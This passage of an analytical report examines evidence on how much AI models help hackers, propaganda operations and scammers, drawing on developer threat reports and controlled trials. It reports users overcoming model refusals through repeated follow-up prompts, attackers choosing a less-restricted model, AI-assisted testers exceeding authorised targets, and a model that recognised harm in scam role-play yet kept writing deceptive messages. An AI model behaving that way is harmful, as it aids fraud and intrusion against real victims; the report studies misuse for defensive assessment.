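They also found that an attacker's technical skill only weakly predicted the rest of the score. They removed skill from the score to avoid comparing it with itself, and the correlation was 0.28, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the score. Squaring these correlations shows that skill accounts for only about 8 percent of the variation and the number of techniques for about 7 percent. GTG-1002, the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, scored the maximum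 of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30.

Guru and colleagues conclude from this that skill and breadth are weak predictors of how much uplift an attacker gets. That somewhat overstates the result, because the rest of the score includes impact as well as the model's contribution. The way accounts entered the study could also hide a stronger relationship. Investigators may look closely at a skilled attacker doing fairly ordinary things, but at an unskilled one only after something alarming happens. In a sample of those two types, skill and risk would look less connected than they are among attackers in general.

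### Did uplift grow during the year?

The increase from 33.5 to 56.1 percent may mean that Claude was giving attackers more and more help, but it could also have several other causes.

Anthropic designed the score, applied it and chose the accounts, and its detection methods improved over the year. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. Suppose Anthropic caught 300 suitable accounts in the first half-year, 100 of them medium risk or higher. If better filters then stopped 122 of the low-risk users before they had done enough to be included, the second half-year would have 178 accounts, 100 of them still medium risk or higher. The share would rise from 33 to 56 percent with no increase in the number of higher-risk users. Better detection could also raise the share by finding higher-risk users that investigators would previously have missed.

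Users' requests did change, and this change does not depend on the score. Searches for accounts inside a victim's systems rose by 8.9 percent and automated data theft by 6.2 percent, while the development of malware and other tools fell by 12 percent and phishing by 8.6 percent. These changes suggest more use of AI inside networks, as Guru and colleagues argue. But they are small compared with the 1.7-fold increase in the share of risky accounts, and the median number of techniques stayed at 16. The share may have risen so much because many accounts were near the boundary between low and medium, so that a modest change in behaviour moved a lot of them across it.

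Anthropic's data make it likely that the attackers it caught were moving towards more dangerous work, but the data are much weaker evidence that each attacker was gaining more from AI. If experienced criminals had started using Claude in larger numbers during the year, the scores would have risen even if the model gave each of them the same help as before.

### Experiments with and without AI

Experiments can provide the missing comparison, which is how people perform without AI. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) define human uplift studies as those that measure how AI affects people's performance relative to the status quo, typically through randomised controlled trials. In these trials, researchers set all participants the same task and randomly choose who can use AI. The results of the group without AI show roughly how the other group would have done without it.

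In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues tested 38 novices on eight simple attack tasks, each divided into steps. Some attempts used code written by mid-2025 models, and the rest relied on the internet alone. Over 101 attempts, participants with the AI code got 0.88 of a step further on average (95 percent confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). They completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks.

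The result is less certain than it sounds. When the researchers calculated the effect for each task and combined the results, they estimated a 59 percent chance that a randomly chosen attempt with AI code would beat one without it, with a confidence interval of 46 to 72 percent. That range includes 50 percent, which would mean no difference. Participants who did poorly without help seemed to gain the most, but people who do unusually badly once tend to do better the next time even without help.

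*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial that found less uplift. The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned the trial from RAND, an American research organisation. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three complete chains of attack. Half the participants had access to models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Differences in completion rates between the two groups were generally not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds.

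Almost nobody in either group finished the harder chains, so the trial is a poor test of uplift on difficult attacks. AI could have taken people from a tenth of the way to nearly the end without producing any difference in completions. Novices gained most on the opening questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave them some basic skills or the motivation to keep going. If motivation is part of the reason, AI may increase the number of people who persist with an attack as well as their chance of succeeding.

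Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, but this difference was not significant either. Safeguards slowed people down but did not stop them. Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40 percent of those, or about a fifth of the AI group, needed three or more follow-up attempts.

These results were out of date almost as soon as they appeared. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, using two Claude models available in April 2026. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts with no real hacking knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck. In the original trial, people had used AI models as chatbots, with eight hours to work.

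The follow-up tested the agent and not a new group of people, so strictly speaking it measured capability rather than uplift. But the earlier trial provides a baseline, because almost nobody in it could finish the harder challenges unaided. If an ordinary person can install the agent and get the same result, the uplift on those challenges is close to the maximum. It is uncertain whether the uplift would be as large against a real company, because nobody was defending the systems in the challenges. Sperisen and colleagues recommend that future tests include defenders who can notice an attack and respond.

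### Uplift for experienced attackers

A trial published in November 2026 suggests that even people who already know how to break into networks can gain a great deal from AI. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 penetration testers, whose work is to attack an organisation's systems with its permission. The researchers sorted them into 20 pairs with similar experience and randomly gave one member of each pair an AI agent, Claude Code running a model from DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the open-weight R1. Everyone had eight hours to attack a copy of the same mock company network.

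| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for the weaknesses found | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| Average number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Share who reached the internal network | 65% | 15% |

The tester with AI got the higher score in 18 of the 20 pairs, but the highest score overall, 158, went to someone working without AI. Running the model cost less than $8 a person, about 5 percent of each participant's $150 fee.

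Access to the internal network matters most for judging the threat, because that is usually where an attacker finds the valuable data. Yu and colleagues also let the agent work alone for the same length of time. It scored 76, better than the average tester in either group, but never reached the internal network. A test of the agent alone would therefore have missed the most dangerous effect of giving it to a skilled person. When the agent reported that it had run out of options, one tester told it to search more widely, and it then found a way in. Another tester accepted a similar assessment from the agent and stopped.

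The agent also made the testers' attacks more alike. Of the 13 AI-assisted testers who reached the internal network, 12 came in through the same weak application. Two unaided testers got in by a different route that none of the AI group managed to use. This uplift may be fragile, since a defender who fixed that application might have kept most of the AI-assisted testers out.

Using AI caused problems for the testers, but some of these would matter little to a criminal. Fifteen of the 20 people with AI went beyond the targets they had permission to attack, compared with two of those without it. That is a serious fault in a professional, but criminals attack without permission anyway. False findings would be more of a nuisance to a criminal. Expert reviewers rejected about a quarter of the AI group's results and about a fifth of the other group's.

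Other evidence is mixed about who gains most. In a three-day contest run by the training company Hack The Box, 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Teams with AI completed challenges at a significantly higher rate, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that experienced teams benefited, while less skilled teams had weaker results with AI. This is the reverse of the pattern among novices in the RAND trial. Neither result is conclusive, because teams chose whether to use AI and those that did may have differed in other ways. In Hack The Box's benchmarks, teams with AI were faster, but the best human team still solved more challenges (Pogorelec, 2026, *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*).

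How much AI helps also depends on the task. EURECOM's *decompiling the synergy how humans and ai team up in reverse engineering* (2025) summarises a study of people working out what unfamiliar software does. With AI, novices understood the code as well as experts did. But AI made people worse at spotting vulnerabilities, because it raised false alarms. AI might therefore help an attacker with one stage of an operation and hinder them in the next.

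### What the trials leave unmeasured

In the worked example, the attacker gained by targeting more companies, though the chance of success at each one fell slightly. The trials instead gave everyone the same targets and time, and measured how well they did. Anthropic's case studies often include the number of targets, but not what the attacker would have achieved without AI. Combining the trial results with the case studies would give a rough estimate of uplift for a particular kind of attacker, if the people in the trial resembled the criminals and the mock network resembled their victims' networks.

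Marginal uplift is harder to estimate, because none of these trials compared a monitored commercial model with an open-weight one on the same tasks. The penetration testers' results suggest that an attacker banned from Claude or ChatGPT would still have plenty of help. Yu and colleagues picked the DeepSeek model partly because it would do the work without frequent interruptions for safety reasons, and its use still came with a large improvement in performance. An attacker who met repeated refusals elsewhere could make the same choice. A trial comparing groups using a monitored model, an open-weight model and no model would show how much help an attacker loses when banned.

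## Reach: whether influence operations found an audience

Developers judge influence operations mainly by reach, or how far the content spreads beyond the accounts the operators control, because an operation can publish thousands of posts that nobody reads. This makes propaganda harder to score than a hacking trial, where researchers can count how many challenges people complete.

### The Breakout Scale

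OpenAI and Anthropic both rate the reach of influence operations on the six-category Breakout Scale. Ben Nimmo published it in 2020 through the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, before he joined OpenAI. "Breakout" is when content passes from an operation's own accounts to real people.

| Category | How far the operation spreads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Tweets praising a Kenyan minister |
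| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform | A French advertising firm's websites |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | "Fish Food", linked to the Russian network Rybar |
| Four | Mainstream media | "No Bell", a probably Russian campaign in Africa |
| Five | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people | "Dark Clark", a Russian campaign in Latin America |
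| Six | A change of policy or other concrete action, or a call for violence | None that OpenAI has reported |

A rating reflects the furthest point an operation reached, not the size of its audience. Fish Food supplied content to Rybar, whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, but OpenAI saw no mainstream news outlets amplifying the content and so put the operation at the top of Category Three. No Bell ranks higher, at the low end of Category Four, because African news sites published its articles, even though one of its Facebook Pages had about 3,000 followers and three others had almost none.

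Developers also seem to draw the boundaries between categories slightly differently. OpenAI has described Category Two as activity on several platforms with no breakout. Anthropic linked an operation that ran about 300 fake influencer accounts on several platforms to officials of the United Arab Emirates, and placed it in Category Three. Anthropic could not confirm that the operation had attracted broad public attention, and did not report that any real community had taken up the content. Under OpenAI's description, it might have been in Category Two, so a difference of one category between two companies' cases may mean very little.

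### Reach and persuasion

The Breakout Scale measures how far a claim spreads, not whether people believe it. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a fake recording that the operators of Dark Clark released during anti-government protests in Bolivia. In it, an employee of the state water company seemed to say that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and shut off the water to La Paz. The government's official denial suggests that the recording had spread widely enough to worry officials, but anyone who first heard the claim through the denial also heard that it was false.

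An operation can also influence people without reaching many of them. Anthropic rated a network that it linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, only Category Two. The network had an AI agent read roughly 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise the account was AI-assisted. A message that seems to come from a friend may well be more persuasive than a stranger's post with thousands of views, but a handful of private conversations barely raises an operation's rating.

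The Emirati operation also targeted a small audience. It wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the United Nations Human Rights Council as seemingly independent witnesses to the war in Sudan. Anthropic could not confirm that the testimony reached the council. If it did, reaching a few diplomats there could have mattered more than reaching all the followers of the 300 accounts.

In their case studies, the developers count views, likes, followers and press coverage, which are fairly good evidence of whether an operation found an audience but poor evidence of whether it changed anyone's mind.

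### The argument that distribution is the bottleneck

OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) contains an early version of the argument that AI makes content easy to produce, but distribution, or getting that content in front of people, remains difficult. This argument still shapes how developers interpret these cases.

The argument starts from the premise that a model can turn a few talking points into dozens of posts almost at once, in languages the operators speak badly or not at all. The case studies support this premise well. The Kenyan operator gave Claude a topic, talking points and hashtags, and got back batches of 50 tweets. The five operations in OpenAI's 2024 report all used the company's models to produce more text, with fewer language errors, than their staff could have written alone.

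The next premise is that audiences were small for some reason other than a shortage of content. Before language models, propagandists could pay people to write posts or copy articles from elsewhere, and much of that material also went unread. If the premise is right, AI lowers the cost of producing content but doesn't remove the main limit on an operation's audience.

The argument also assumes that a model can't supply distribution. An operator still needs accounts with followers, an editor who will publish the work, money for advertising, or a famous person to share it. Building a following takes time, and a platform can quickly end it by closing the account.

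If all of this is true, AI increases the number of posts much faster than the number of people who see them. Suppose an operation publishes 100 posts a month through established accounts, and each gets 500 views, for a total of 50,000. With AI it publishes 1,000 posts, but the extra 900 have to go out through new accounts and get five views each. The total rises to 54,500 views, an increase of only 9 percent.

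The assumption about distribution is the weakest part of the argument. Editors decide what to publish partly by how well it is written, so a model that improves the writing may also improve the distribution. Social media platforms show posts to people who don't follow the account, so posting more could also help an operation find an audience. If every post had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming popular, an operation with 50 posts would have about a 5 percent chance of at least one popular post, and one with 5,000 would have a 99 percent chance. In practice the chances are probably not independent, because a platform that ignores or removes one post from a network of fake accounts is likely to treat the others the same way.

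### Operations that published a lot and reached few people

The first evidence for the argument came from five operations that OpenAI disrupted in the three months before May 2024. Two were Russian, one was Chinese, one was Iranian, and a company in Israel ran the fifth. They posted on platforms including X, Telegram, Facebook and Medium, and none scored higher than Category Two. Some used the models to write replies to their own posts, which made the posts look popular without attracting real readers. Some also published the models' refusal messages by mistake, a sign that nobody was checking the output.

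Josh Goldstein, who studied AI and security at Georgetown University, warned in GZERO Media's *Generative influence* that people "should not over-index" on that report. This was sensible advice, because five operations caught in one short period could not show what other operators were doing. The models have also improved enormously since, so the 2024 results are now mainly useful as a baseline.

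Several later operations still had the same problem. Anthropic put the Kenyan tweets in Category One because they stayed among fake accounts and local influencers on a single platform. The operator had used the same template, word for word, to advertise retail brands, so it was probably a marketing business selling political posts as another product.

A French advertising firm's operation was a more extreme case of high volume, with 8,913 articles across about 70 websites. Anthropic put it in Category Two. An operator who owns a website can publish on it freely, but that doesn't bring visitors.

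In a Chinese operation that OpenAI calls "Nine-emdash Line", often only other accounts in the same network replied to or reposted the content. OpenAI also rated this operation Category Two. Posts in the campaign against Takaichi typically had no likes or replies, and OpenAI found no meaningful breakout in the Chinese campaign about American data centres.

The International Burke Institute, the fake Russian research body that OpenAI exposed in August 2026, did a little better. Most of its social media posts had few views, and its official accounts had few subscribers. But the operation's Telegram channels generally had between 10,000 and 20,000 followers each, and OpenAI put the operation at the lower end of Category Three. ChatGPT wrote posts for one of these channels, the German-language "Lahme Ente" (lame duck). It also made logos, which may have made the channels look more professional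 but are unlikely to explain their thousands of subscribers. Some of those subscribers may have been fake.

These results fit the argument but don't prove it, because the operations differed in subject, language, skill and budget as well as in distribution. An operation that a developer bans early also has little time to find an audience.

### Seven tweets from one prompt

Fish Food offers a better comparison because it removes some of those differences. One of its operators used a single prompt to generate seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. Their view counts ranged from 57 to more than 150,000.

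The account behind the most popular tweet had more than 600,000 followers, while the account behind the least popular had 827. OpenAI concluded that follower counts were a more likely explanation for the difference in popularity than the use of AI. That is reasonable, since the same model wrote all six tweets at the same time from the same instructions.

Follower counts don't fully explain the difference in views, however. The larger account had about 725 times as many followers, but its tweet had more than 2,600 times as many views. The popular tweet had about one view for every four followers, compared with about one for every 15 for the unpopular tweet. The larger account may have had more active followers, X may have recommended its tweet to more people, or its wording may have been more interesting. Because AI wrote all the tweets, the comparison can't show whether a human writer would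 have done better or worse. It does show that AI-generated text can reach a large audience through a popular account and almost nobody through an unpopular one.

An operator could try to make up the difference by posting more, but matching the popular tweet's views would take more than 2,600 tweets with 57 views each. Even then, most of the views might come from the same small group of followers.

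Rybar's own business plans also suggest that distribution is the main expense. The main Fish Food user asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services Rybar could offer clients, including running X and Telegram accounts, paying for publication in French-language media, and providing a network of accounts to amplify the content. Other prompts concerned local agents and large public events in Africa, with an annual budget of up to $600,000 for the most ambitious project. OpenAI found no activity in Africa that matched these sales pitches, so Rybar may never have found a buyer.

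Follower count alone doesn't explain the reach of the Russian operation "Stop News." Its TikTok channel, which featured an AI newsreader, had about 1,900 followers, but its videos drew anywhere from 87 to 63,300 views, according to OpenAI. TikTok's recommendations probably explain the gap, and they give an operator who can make many videos cheaply a few chances at a large audience. The benefit seems to have been small here, because OpenAI saw no evidence that people had reshared the operation's videos on YouTube or that the media had cited them. OpenAI has since revisited its original Category Three rating for the operation.

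### Articles placed in real news outlets

Influence operations have done better at finding an audience when news outlets have published their material. In early 2025, Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025) reported that a Chinese operation had used ChatGPT to produce articles critical of the United States, which then appeared on Latin American news sites. ChatGPT made it easier to write in Spanish, but at least some of the articles ran as sponsored content, which means that someone paid to have them published.

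The No Bell operation shows how a fake expert can be published. OpenAI named it after an article arguing that Angola's president should win the Nobel Peace Prize. The article's author wanted to use it to annoy Donald Trump's team. Many of the operation's articles carried the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a researcher with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles under that name but no credible evidence that Godsin existed. His photograph matched one on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg.

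The operator asked ChatGPT to write like a human journalist and sometimes to leave out em dashes, which readers often associate with AI. A Ghanaian site published one article with a sentence left garbled after someone had removed the dashes, which suggests that at least one outlet was not editing very carefully. If so, the quality of the writing may have mattered less than a supply of free articles from someone who looked like an expert.

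A similar campaign in Argentina, "Trolling Stone", also reached the low end of Category Four. It defended Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian whom Argentine authorities had arrested as an alleged cult leader, and attacked the Argentine edition of *Rolling Stone* for its coverage of him. Its instructions required each fake account to post 20 times a day, but typical Facebook posts drew fewer than ten reactions, and most of the comments appeared under articles that the operation had also written. The campaign received this rating because some regional news outlets published its articles. OpenAI could not establish how the articles were submitted or why the outlets accepted them.

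Anthropic also gave Category Four to an operation that used Central African radio. Unlike a new social media account, a radio station already has listeners, so, as with the news sites, the audience was there before anyone used AI.

The Category Four cases fit the distribution argument better than their ratings suggest. The operators used AI in all of them, but they reached the mainstream through existing outlets, and their own social media accounts usually failed. Still, the cases weaken any conclusion that AI-assisted propaganda never finds an audience.

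### Dark Clark

In October 2026, OpenAI gave its first Category Five rating to Dark Clark, an influence operation that targeted several Latin American countries and mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation there. OpenAI based the rating on an episode in Peru that drew a public response from a politician, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

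The operators claimed that in May 2026 they had emailed schools from an address that appeared to belong to Lima's regional education authority. In the email, they told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader during the Second World War. Some Ukrainians admire Bandera for seeking independence, but many Poles hate him because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles. A Peruvian news outlet reported that one school had held such an event, and the story then reached the Polish press. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting a ban on entry for people who professed support for Bandera.

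A person could have written the email in a few minutes without AI. The email worked because the sender looked official, at least one school obeyed, and journalists in two countries reported it. The story also drew on an old quarrel between Poles and Ukrainians.

Dark Clark's operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their superiors. In most cases OpenAI did not see them using its models to produce campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operation's most elaborate creation, a research platform called the Social Research Center, depended largely on human work.

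The Social Research Center presented itself as a specialist in relations between India and Latin America. The operators controlled it through an invented woman named Mia Clark and hired real researchers in the region, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, notes that OpenAI identified more than 60 articles published through the centre. Much of the material was original research by these employees, whereas the Burke Institute had copied articles from real academics. Neither organisation relied on a chatbot for most of its published work.

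Antoniuk reports that the operators used ChatGPT to prepare fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of these circulated online. The operation also spread fake clips of Ukraine's consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians. Some of the false claims prompted fact-checks and official denials, so the material reached real people. AI may well have made these fakes faster to produce or more convincing. But NPR reports that AI-generated fakes were a minority of the operators' work, and neither the Peruvian email nor the fake research centre required a language model.

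How much the operation achieved is also uncertain. Its operators sometimes took credit for events they had nothing to do with. For example, they claimed to be behind a false story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs, but investigators had previously linked that story to Politology. OpenAI could confirm that stories about the Peruvian event had appeared in the press, but some of the evidence that the operators caused the event comes from the operators' own reports.

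OpenAI compared Dark Clark to a 2020 Russian operation that predated ChatGPT and posed as an independent news outlet. It found that both Dark Clark and the Iranian campaign it exposed on the same day "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". The Category Five rating is therefore strong evidence that an operation using AI can reach a politician, but weak evidence that AI gave it that reach. Most of the public campaign could have gone ahead in the same form if the operators had written their reports without AI.

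AI could still have mattered because it saved the operators time on reports and translation, which they could spend inventing events and managing researchers. OpenAI could not see how they used that time. Darren Linvill, a specialist in online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that the operators had been looking for a shortcut, and that the shortcut helped get them caught.

### Bogus Bylines

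The Iranian campaign, which OpenAI calls "Bogus Bylines", challenges the distribution argument more seriously. Its operators invented seven journalists. They used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the US-Iran war and to write emails offering them to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under the false names in roughly a dozen outlets, dating from July 2025 to October 2026. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers.

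The same operators had ChatGPT write batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which attracted few likes, views or replies. OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the comments Category Two. As in Fish Food, people using the same model got very different results depending on how they distributed its output. But in Bogus Bylines, the model also helped the operators get the articles published, because it wrote the emails and improved the drafts that editors had to approve.

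Linvill thinks AI made the writing sound authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which an Iranian operation would have found much harder a few years earlier. If he is right, content affects distribution, because a model that can't give a propagandist an audience can still help the propagandist convince someone who has one.

The number of placements probably overstates how many editors the operation fooled. One of the invented journalists posted on Daily Kos, an American political site, but in a community section that anyone can join and where staff don't review posts before publication. The Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, is better evidence that the operation fooled editors. NBC News, cited by NPR, reported that the outlet published at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors and has since taken down their author pages.

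Getting published didn't guarantee readers either. Johnson notes that the articles often drew few comments or reactions on social media. An outlet's two million followers could have seen a link to an article, but far fewer may have read it.

This is the clearest of these cases in which AI plausibly increased an operation's reach, though without ChatGPT the operators might have hired a fluent writer and placed just as many articles. It also suggests a fairly easy defence, which is to check that the author exists. Editors have to do this because they can no longer rely on the clumsy English that used to give some propagandists away. In the No Bell case, OpenAI searched Norway's national research database and the University of Bergen's library for Manuel Godsin and found nothing.

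### What the ratings show over time

The highest rating OpenAI gave an influence operation rose from Category Two in May 2024 to Category Five in October 2026. This could mean that AI is making these operations more effective, but the ratings alone can't show that. OpenAI investigated more operations over that period, making it more likely to find an unusually successful one. The operators' methods also differed, with most of the 2024 operations relying on social media and their own websites, while the later ones with high ratings got into independent news outlets.

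Most campaigns still rate Category One or Two on the Breakout Scale, according to Johnson. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, and that operations that placed content in real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. This supports the distribution argument, but part of the result is true by definition, because the scale puts any operation that gets into the mainstream media in Category Four, even if nobody reads the article. To test the pattern properly, researchers would need to compare how many people read each article with how many saw the fake accounts' posts.

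Borrowing an audience also takes people and money, which may limit how many groups can do it. Politology, the Russian organisation that OpenAI thought might have links to Dark Clark, reportedly had more than 60 operatives. Lautman describes an investigation of leaked documents, led by the journalism group Forbidden Stories, which found that the operatives recruited journalists and paid local outlets to publish stories. A second investigation found invoices showing that Politology had paid for ChatGPT and Claude, but it did not connect those accounts to Dark Clark. For an organisation like this, a chatbot subscription is a small addition to its existing distribution network.

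### A propaganda site before and after AI

A study of a Russian-linked website comes closer to isolating what AI changes. Wack, Linvill and colleagues (2025, *PNAS Nexus*) compared the site's articles from before and after it adopted a language model. The publisher and its general purpose stayed the same, which avoids some of the problems of comparing a Kenyan marketer with a Russian intelligence network.

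After the site adopted the model, it published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In the researchers' survey experiment, readers found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones, so the site had increased its output without an obvious loss of quality.

This supports the premise that AI makes content cheaper to produce, and it adds evidence on persuasion that the developers' case studies lack. It also rules out the possibility that AI-written propaganda is plentiful but too poor to convince anyone. The before-and-after comparison is limited because the site's staff, budget or instructions could have changed at about the same time as its software.

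The experiment couldn't test whether the articles would find an audience, because the researchers gave people the articles to read. Outside a survey, the site would have to attract readers itself. If it published twice as many equally persuasive articles, it could persuade up to twice as many people, provided each article had as many readers as before. If total visits stayed the same, the total effect would hardly change.

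## Labour: what fraud operations used models for

Fraud takes a lot of work. Fraudsters have to find people to cheat, talk to them for days or weeks, translate messages, keep records and collect the money. A language model can help with most of this, but it may only be replacing translators, chat operators and clerks whom fraudsters used to pay, without giving the fraudsters an ability they could not have hired. It can still increase the harm, because a gang with cheaper labour can go after more people.

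### The three stages of a scam

OpenAI divides a scam into three stages: the ping (first contact), the zing (stirring emotion) and the sting (taking the money). The ping usually appeals to something that interests the target. One network replied to Facebook posts about golf, often by American men in their 40s who worked in medicine. The zing can come in the same message, as when a stranger texts an offer of high pay for very little work. For the sting, a romance scammer might invent a financial crisis, while a "task" scammer tells people they must pay before they can withdraw their earnings, which don't exist.

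None of these stages requires AI, and nineteenth-century fraudsters managed them by letter and telegram. OpenAI also thinks how a scam reaches people plays a large part in its success, however much AI the scammers use.

Most of the labour goes into the first two stages, contacting victims and building their trust. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from romance scams that lead to fake investments. Most were low-level workers, many of them trafficking victims whom gangs had forced to work in compounds in Southeast Asia. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 percent of the staff worked on these two stages, following scripts, and passed promising victims to senior staff, who took the money. A model that could only chat could therefore take over most of the division's jobs.

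Gressel and colleagues asked 34 of the insiders about AI between late 2024 and 2025, and all of them said ChatGPT was part of daily operations. Workers used it to polish drafts, translate messages into languages such as Arabic and Portuguese, and suggest replies to a victim's latest message. Some gangs were testing whether one worker could use AI to talk to several victims at once, but nobody described a scam that ran without people. The main reason the insiders gave was that trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for automated access to a model.

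### Date Bait

Date Bait, the Cambodian romance scam aimed at Indonesian men, used AI at all three stages. For the ping, the gang used ChatGPT to write advertisements for its fake dating service, "Klub Romantis". When men clicked on them, the chatbot receptionist offered a menu of women and relationships. The chatbot did the work of a junior employee, but it could greet many men at once and at any hour. The gang still had to pay to find the men through targeted advertisements, which OpenAI thinks were a key reason people responded.

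Once the men had moved to Telegram, the gang invited them to join dating platforms such as "LoveCode", where a feed of AI-generated announcements congratulated imaginary customers on finishing "missions" and winning prizes. A "mentor" then used ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed each man to pay for missions of his own, such as buying a "VIP card" or paying a hotel deposit. For the sting, which the scammers called the "kill", they invented a final large fee, such as a "verification deposit".

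The gang used ChatGPT to translate for its staff and write daily reports on the victims. It also used ChatGPT to track the performance of its lead generation, reception and supervision departments and to analyse the accounts.

A gang could hire a copywriter, an interpreter, a bookkeeper and a part-time programmer to do all of this work. Date Bait is therefore good evidence that AI can replace paid labour in a scam, but weak evidence that it gives scammers new abilities. The automated chatbot was the most unusual part, because most scammers OpenAI had caught typed their requests into ChatGPT by hand.

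### False Witness

"False Witness", another operation very likely based in Cambodia, targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. The scammers invented at least six law firms and advertised help recovering the losses. They also impersonated real lawyers and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where Americans report online fraud.

The scammers claimed to work under the supervision of the International Criminal Court and promised to charge nothing until a victim had recovered all their money. They then asked for a 15 percent "service fee" before releasing any of it, along with deposits and consultation fees. They used ChatGPT to make a fake membership card for the New York State Bar Association and confidentiality agreements meant to discourage victims from asking anyone else for help.

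The scammers used ChatGPT most often for translation, and they sometimes asked for a reply in "American English" or in the style of a lawyer. Cheap labour could not replace this as easily as the work in Date Bait, because a gang in Cambodia can find people to copy and paste from a script but probably not many who can improvise like an American lawyer. If the gang couldn't have hired such people, the model gave it something close to a new ability, but if stock letters and an ordinary translation program would have been enough, the model only improved the wording.

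### The fake dating apps

In 2025, people still did most of the chatting in fraud operations. By April 2026, a Chinese app studio that Anthropic tracks as GTG-15001 had automated most of it. The studio ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised their profiles as fully human, but about three-quarters of the profiles that users saw were AI personas. Over two weeks, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 personas talking to at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote roughly 2.36 million messages for these personas.

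That is about 169,000 messages a day. A person sending one message a minute for ten hours would send 600, so the studio would have needed around 280 people working every day to match that output. This is a rough estimate of the labour the model may have replaced.

The studio still hired gig workers to make live video calls and follow users back on social media, which reassured users who suspected they were talking to a bot. For each message, a smaller model from another company generated three possible replies, and the worker tapped one. The studio paid the workers per message, call and follow.

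The apps also changed how the scam made money. Users had a limited allowance of messages and matches and bought more with in-app coins, so the studio earned money from the conversations and didn't need a senior scammer to ask for a large payment. This probably made automation easier. It also makes the case hard to compare with a romance scam that takes someone's savings, since many of the 25,000 people may have spent little or nothing.

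Individually, the conversations looked like ordinary role-play, with no sign of the payments or the deception. In a small number of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, the model's reasoning identified the harm, but the model stayed in character. In some of these, users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress.

### North Korean job fraud

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a different kind of fraud, in which the fraudsters did the work their victims paid for. North Korean operatives used false identities to get remote jobs at Western technology companies. Their salaries fund North Korea's weapons programmes and help it evade international sanctions.

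Claude helped the operatives invent work histories, write job applications and prepare for interviews, but they used it mostly after they were hired. Anthropic judged that about 80 percent of their use was consistent with having a job.

| What the operatives used Claude for | Share of activity |
|---|---|
| Building the visible parts of websites and apps | 61% |
| General programming | 26% |
| Preparing for interviews | 10% |
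| Programming servers and databases | 3% |

Anthropic found that the North Korean operatives seemed unable to write code, fix errors or communicate professionally in English without Claude. In its examples, which it reconstructed for publication, they ask how to use Outlook and what a smiley emoticon means. Earlier North Korean IT workers had trained for years at elite universities, which limited how many the government could send out. If people with little training can now hold the same jobs, AI has removed much of that limit.

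Claude's help with programming looks like a new ability for an individual operative, but for the North Korean government it is closer to a saving on training, because the scheme existed before language models and already made money. The FBI's estimate of hundreds of millions of dollars a year is for the whole scheme, not for what AI added to it. Anthropic also had a skewed view of the workforce, because an operative who could program well would have less reason to ask Claude for help. The accounts it found may therefore have belonged to the weakest workers.

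### What the scammers' own figures are worth

As with Date Bait, OpenAI's evidence of how much money the False Witness scammers took came mainly from what they typed into ChatGPT. Their messages suggested that some victims had lost thousands of dollars each, but OpenAI could not verify this.

Some scam workers may inflate their results out of fear, because managers in the compounds that Gressel and colleagues describe threaten them with violence if they miss their quotas. Other figures are forecasts, such as the "kill" value in Date Bait's daily reports, which was the amount the gang hoped to take from a victim. Adding up those values would not give the gang's income. Payment totals can also overstate victims' losses, because investment scammers often let victims withdraw small sums early on to win their trust.

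Developers can also get figures wrong. OpenAI published a letter in which Date Bait's scammers demanded 20.5 million Indonesian rupiah, which OpenAI valued at $12,000. It was worth about $1,200 at the time.

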